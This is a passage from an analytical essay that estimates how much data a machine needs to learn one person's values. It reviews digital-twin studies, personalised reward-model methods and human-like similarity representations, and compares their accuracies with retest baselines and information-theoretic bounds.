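The earlier objection about elephants also applies here, because such a direction is short only because the model already contains the concept. A direction made of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, but the knowledge of what counts as good is spread through the parameters that compute and use the direction. In a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, this knowledge takes at most 64 billion bits, but that limit also covers everything else the model knows,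 such as chemistry and French grammar.

The objection is correct about K(V), but a machine built on the model needs only K(V|θ), and the few directions are relevant to that. If 100 directions were enough and people's weights on them varied independently, then by the earlier calculation for independent traits, learning each weight to within a tenth of a standard deviation would take at least about 1,760 comparisons if 75 per cent of the answers were correct. But if the model's concept of goodness differs from the user's, adjusting these weights can't correct the difference.

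### Representations that resemble people's

A learner gains more from each answer when its concepts resemble the user's. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that receives a penalty for stealing candy. If the robot groups actions as people do, it will also avoid other kinds of theft. If it groups stealing candy with other actions involving sweets, it may learn to avoid the kitchen cupboard.

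Wynn and colleagues simulated agents that learned to choose between short descriptions of actions. At each step, an agent picked one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50 and received a noisy score for how moral it was. Every agent had a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions was, and used it to estimate the scores of actions it had not yet tried. They collected similarity judgements from people and from several language models, as well as human judgements on ten aspects of values, including honesty and fairness.

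Agents with more human-like similarity tables learned the values faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on actions they had not encountered before. The paper's mathematical analysis also predicts that errors grow as the learner's similarity judgments diverge from the teacher's. Misjudging how new actions resemble familiar ones increases these errors more than misjudging how the familiar ones resemble each other.

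The experiments with language models show a correlation, and models with more human-like representations may also be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues controlled the cause more directly in simulations with artificial scores, by starting with a perfect similarity table and gradually corrupting it. But they had computed the perfect table from the scores the agent was supposed to learn. If similarity depends only on the difference between two scores, such a table determines all 50 scores except for an added constant and a reversal of sign. The agent needed few examples because the table already contained nearly all of the answer.

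Human similarity judgements are a more realistic source of this knowledge, since people can judge whether two actions are alike without rating either of them. People still have to provide this data, and fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, more than most users would be willing to judge. But a machine could collect the judgements once and reuse them for everyone who groups actions similarly.

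## Studies that predict individual people

A model can learn what a user has in common with other people from those people's text and choices. How much more data it needs from the user depends on how far the user differs from what it would predict without that data. To measure this, researchers collect data from a person, hide some of the person's answers, and compare how well a model predicts the hidden answers with and without the rest of the data.

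### The average and the retest

If 70 per cent of a hotel's guests choose coffee over tea, a machine that always predicts coffee is right 70 per cent of the time without using data about any particular guest. Adding each guest's age and country might raise this to 72 per cent. Only accuracy above 72 per cent comes from data specific to the individual.

Researchers also need to know how consistent people are, so they ask the same questions again, often after two weeks, and count how many answers match. If participants repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a model that predicts 76 per cent of them has closed half of the gap between the 72 per cent baseline and 80 per cent.

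This retest figure is not a strict ceiling on prediction accuracy, though researchers often treat it as one. Suppose a guest asks for coffee on nine mornings out of ten, at random. Two of the guest's answers match only 82 per cent of the time, but a machine that always predicts coffee is right 90 per cent of the time. Memory can also make the retest figure too high. Someone who answers by tossing a coin, then remembers and repeats the answer two weeks later, looks perfectly consistent, even though no machine could have predicted the original answer better than chance.

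### Interviews with a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. A language model then received one participant's data at a time, with instructions to answer as that person would.

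In 2024 the researchers reported that simulations based on the interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers when retested. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70 per cent on the same measure. A later revision of the study, which uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, reports the raw accuracies.

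On 150 survey questions, guessing at random was right 35 per cent of the time, and always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent. Given demographic facts, the model was right 60.4 per cent of the time, only 1.1 points better than choosing the most common answer. The interview raised its accuracy to 69.4 per cent, the person's other survey answers raised it to 69.3, and the two together raised it to 72.8. When retested, participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers, so the combined data closed 65 per cent of the gap between demographics and the retest.

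Some of this was retrieval, because even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, the interviews still stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

Park and colleagues also deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview transcript, and accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The average transcript has 6,491 words, or about 37,000 bits at Shannon's rate for English, so about 7,400 bits provided three-quarters of the interview's benefit. A random fifth of a conversation probably still touches on most of its subjects, so using only the first 24 minutes might have given lower accuracy.

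Data from other people made each participant's data more useful. An open-weight model given the interviews and surveys scored 69.0 per cent. After training on other participants' answers to the same questions, it scored 75.2 per cent with no additional data from the person it was predicting. A model trained the same way but given only demographic facts scored 62.2 per cent.

The extra data did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with only demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and those with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. People therefore differed consistently in how they divide money, but the simulations did not capture those differences even with two hours of interview data.

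### Digital twins and their failures

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that imitates one real person using their recorded answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building them, with answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on topics including personality, intelligence and economic choices. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering, including a retest. The researchers gave the model 412 of a person's answers and asked it to predict the other 88, which came from classic experiments on biases and a study of shopping decisions.

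The twins scored 71.7 per cent and the participants' retest scored 81.7, so the twins were about 88 per cent as accurate as people's own repeated answers. That ratio is less impressive given that random guessing reaches 72 per cent by the same calculation. Random guesses scored 59.2 per cent because the measure gives partial credit for near misses on a numerical scale. Toubia and colleagues did not test twins that had only demographic facts, so their result doesn't show how much the other answers contributed.

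*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. In it, 1,784 of the same people returned for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions. The twins were now given all 500 earlier answers and scored 74.8 per cent. Twins given 14 demographic facts scored 74.6, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be due to chance.

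| Study | People | Data per person | Demographics only | With the person's data | Own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, attitudes | 1,052 | Two-hour interview and surveys | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues, biases and shopping | 2,058 | 412 answers | – | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, new studies | 1,784 | 500 answers | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |

Average accuracy can miss some of what the twins learned. Suppose one person rates their lack of control at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 4. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second has learned which person feels less in control. Across people, the full twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real answers, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. By the earlier calculation for bell-curve traits, a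 correlation of 0.20 supplies only about 0.03 bits per answer.

Much of the problem was that the twins stayed too close to the model's general expectations. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own. A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full record of 128,000, which fits the argument in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* that a kilobyte or so of test scores and background facts contains much of what is predictable about someone. On new subjects, though, the predictable part was small. Newer models made little difference, and the best correlation in any version was 0.23.

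Park and colleagues later repeated some of these tests on their own participants. Simulations with only demographic facts again resembled a generic person, matching the generic model's answers 75 per cent of the time and the real person's 61 per cent. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic model 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent. The most likely reason for the better result is that the interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, as does the General Social Survey. The economic games had less in common with the interviews, and the extra data did not help there in this study either. A thousand bits about a person may therefore be enough to predict some choices but nearly useless for predicting others.

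The shortage of information also affects some people more than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. In the other study, richer data reduced the difference between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. People the model would otherwise misjudge have the most to gain from supplying data.

### Fitting a reward model to one user

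Few users would sit through a two-hour interview before asking a machine for help. Several methods instead try to learn a user's preferences from a handful of comparisons, by modeling each person's preferences as a mixture of components shared by all users.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many users' comparisons to give every response several scores, one per component. These scores are the features of a linear reward model, so the method only has to find the weights for a new user. Bose, Xiong and colleagues have since told other researchers that a bug affected the published accuracies, so those figures are unreliable.

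*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* tested a similar method on users simulated by a language model. The method scored 77 per cent after 5 answers, 83 after 10 and 85 after 20, while an older method scored 78, 80 and 80. The paper's text and table differ on whether these figures measure how well the method ranks responses or how often the judge prefers its responses. In another experiment, with 40 answers per user, using more than six components brought little improvement.

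Each simulated user had two of seven traits, such as liking short or long responses, which makes 84 possible users. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 84, or 6.4 bits, so seven answers without mistakes could supply enough information. The score rose little after ten answers, as this calculation would suggest.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used harder simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always answered consistently. The paper's method predicted about 70 per cent of a new user's choices after 10 answers, had adapted well by 30, and improved only slightly after that. Specifying 13 likes and dislikes takes up to 13 bits, and 10 answers supply at most 10, so the method must have reached 70 per cent without reliably identifying all of them.

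In both experiments, accuracy leveled off once the number of answers reached roughly two or three times the number of bits in a simulated user. The number of answers needed depends on how complicated the researchers made the simulated users, and the results don't estimate how complicated real people are.

The new user's answers are also only a small part of the data. Barreto and colleagues learned the shared components from about 61,000 comparisons. They prove that, for a fixed number of comparisons, their guarantee is strongest when each one comes from a different person. If the number of people is fixed instead, part of the error bound remains however many comparisons each person answers, because the model can't learn about kinds of preference that nobody in the group has.

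Results with real people are less encouraging. The factorization study recruited 28 volunteers, learned their weights from 15 comparisons each, and then showed them personalised responses alongside GPT-4o's default ones. The volunteers chose the personalised response 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. But the study didn't test responses adjusted to the average volunteer. If most of the 28 wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, shortening everyone's answers could have led to many of the same choices.

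Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate these effects by dividing each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. One of their datasets, Community Alignment, contains real people's choices between language model responses. They used 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The original reward model correctly predicted 64.0 per cent of the choices it hadn't seen. Learning the shared part raised this to about 67 per cent, and adding the personal deviations changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal deviations didn't improve predictions for people with more than 200 comparisons either.

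For 60 new users, the researchers fitted personal deviations to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. With 5 comparisons, the predictions were 1.2 percentage points worse than those made by treating each user as average, because the deviations were fitted to noise. The difference shrank to zero with more comparisons, but the personal deviations never improved the predictions.

| Users | Answers from each new user | Result |
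|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two of seven traits | 5, 10, 20 | Score of 77%, 83%, 85% |
| Simulated, 13 likes or dislikes | 10 | About 70% of choices predicted |
| Simulated, 13 likes or dislikes | 30 and more | Well adapted by 30, slight gains after |
| 28 volunteers | 15 | Personalised response preferred in 67% of choices |
| 60 real users | 5 | 1.2 points worse than the average user's weights |
| 60 real users | 10 to 50 | No gain over the average user's weights |

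Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect individual preferences by planting an artificial one in data from PRISM, another collection of real people's choices. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so there were enough answers to detect a strong preference that the model represents clearly. They acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or represented differently.

The representation may be at fault. Their components came from the internal features of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained on many people's comparisons without distinguishing between the people. Barreto and colleagues found that re-weighting such features for each user did no better than treating all users alike. Training a model to predict what people prefer on average does little to preserve the details on which they disagree.

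### How many answers ten numbers need

Suppose that ten independent numbers describe how a person differs from the average, and that a machine must learn each one to 5 bits of precision (32 levels), or 50 bits in total. If the person answers correctly 75 per cent of the time, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits, so the machine needs at least about 265 answers. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* predicts that accuracy will level off after about 150 answers. With simulated users, accuracy levelled off after 10 to 30.

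One explanation for the gap is that good predictions require much less precision than 5 bits. If the numbers are weights that follow a bell curve, describing each with b bits leaves a typical error of 2^(−b) standard deviations. The estimated weights then differ in direction from the true ones by an angle whose sine is about 2^(−b). For randomly drawn pairs of options, the fraction of preferences the machine gets wrong is that angle divided by 180 degrees. One bit per weight gives an angle of 30 degrees, so the machine gets one pair in six wrong.

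| Bits per number | Total bits | Minimum answers | True preferences predicted | The person's answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 27 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 10 | 53 | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 106 | 92% | 71% |
| 3.3 | 33 | 176 | 97% | 73% |
| 5 | 50 | 265 | 99% | 74% |

The last column is lower because the person makes mistakes, so even a machine that knew the weights exactly would predict only 75 per cent of the answers. Going from 106 to 265 answers would raise the measured accuracy by about three points, so a graph of the results would look nearly flat from somewhere between 100 and 200 answers. The prediction of 150 is therefore reasonable for a person who fits these assumptions. None of the experiments with new users tests it, because those with real people stop at 50 answers and the results for simulated users levelled off long before 150.

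People may also make fewer mistakes than the estimate assumes. Someone who answered yes/no questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would repeat only 62.5 per cent of their answers, but survey participants repeat about 80 per cent. If the questions were all yes/no, that would mean participants answer correctly 89 per cent of the time. Each answer would then carry up to 0.49 bits, and the minimum number of answers needed for 50 bits would fall from 265 to about 100. But choices between two long responses from a language model are probably less consistent than answers about religion or politics, and people look more reliable than they are when they repeat an answer from memory.

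In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 15 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty were more useful than 40 random ones. Choosing questions well can bring a learner closer to the minimum of 265, but that figure already assumes that every answer carries as much information as it can. A learner can go below 265 only if the questions are also easier to answer correctly.

With a strong prior, the machine can need fewer answers than this. If it can guess each of the ten numbers in advance to within half of its usual spread, it needs one bit less for each, which saves at least 53 answers. For image generation, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) starts each user from shared weights and adds a personal deviation. It reports that this is particularly useful when a user has made only a few comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a method that needs no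 comparisons and instead uses text the user has already written, such as product reviews. On three datasets, the method matched one that learns from each user's labelled examples.

The estimate can also be compared with the result on Community Alignment, where personal weights didn't noticeably improve the predictions. A typical user there had about 135 comparisons for training, after the researchers set aside two-fifths for tuning and testing. At 0.19 bits each, these could supply up to 25 bits, or 2.5 bits for each of ten numbers. That should have been enough for a noticeable improvement if the comparisons were informative and users differed along ten components in the way the estimate assumes, so at least one of these assumptions fails for these users. They may mostly agree about what makes a good response, choose more erratically than 75 per cent accuracy implies, or differ in ways that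 the components leave out. A machine would need very little data from each user if they mostly agree, and a different kind of data if the components leave out their differences.

### Choices that average accuracy leaves out

These studies weight every question equally, so a serious error about a rare decision barely affects the score. If one of 150 questions concerned emergency surgery, predicting everyone's answer to it wrong would lower the score by 0.7 points.

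Toubia and colleagues included one question of this sort, about a flu with a 10 per cent chance of killing those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5 per cent chance of killing the patient. About 45 per cent of participants said they would refuse the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their twins did. The twins were wrong about at least 41 per cent of the people, despite an average score of 72 per cent and access to hundreds of each person's answers.

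Preferences that nobody asks about are even harder to assess, because a study has no hidden answer to compare with the prediction. The results for new topics suggest that answers to hundreds of other questions may be of little help in predicting these preferences. For example, someone can describe their job, faith and family for two hours without revealing whether they would want a machine to read their messages after their death.

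A retest after two weeks also doesn't measure changes over years. If a trait has a correlation of 0.7 with its value five years earlier, even a perfect record of the old value would reduce the usual 3.3 bits by only about half a bit, so a machine would have to learn most of the trait again.

A correct prediction of someone's answer can reproduce a mistake. In one classic experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will happen, and the best strategy is always to pick the likelier one. About 30 per cent of participants did so, while their twins always did. The twins predicted the participants less accurately because they made choices that would have won more often, and winning is presumably what the participants wanted. Toubia and colleagues ask whether a twin should copy such errors or be an improved version of the person.

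It is less clear which answers to the vaccine question are mistakes. Refusing doubles the risk of death for someone who is sure to catch the flu, and psychologists call choosing to refuse anyway omission bias. But a person may sincerely think it worse to die from an injection they chose than from an illness they didn't choose. Even if a twin predicted every refusal, its predictions would not show which of the people refusing would be grateful to a doctor who overruled them.
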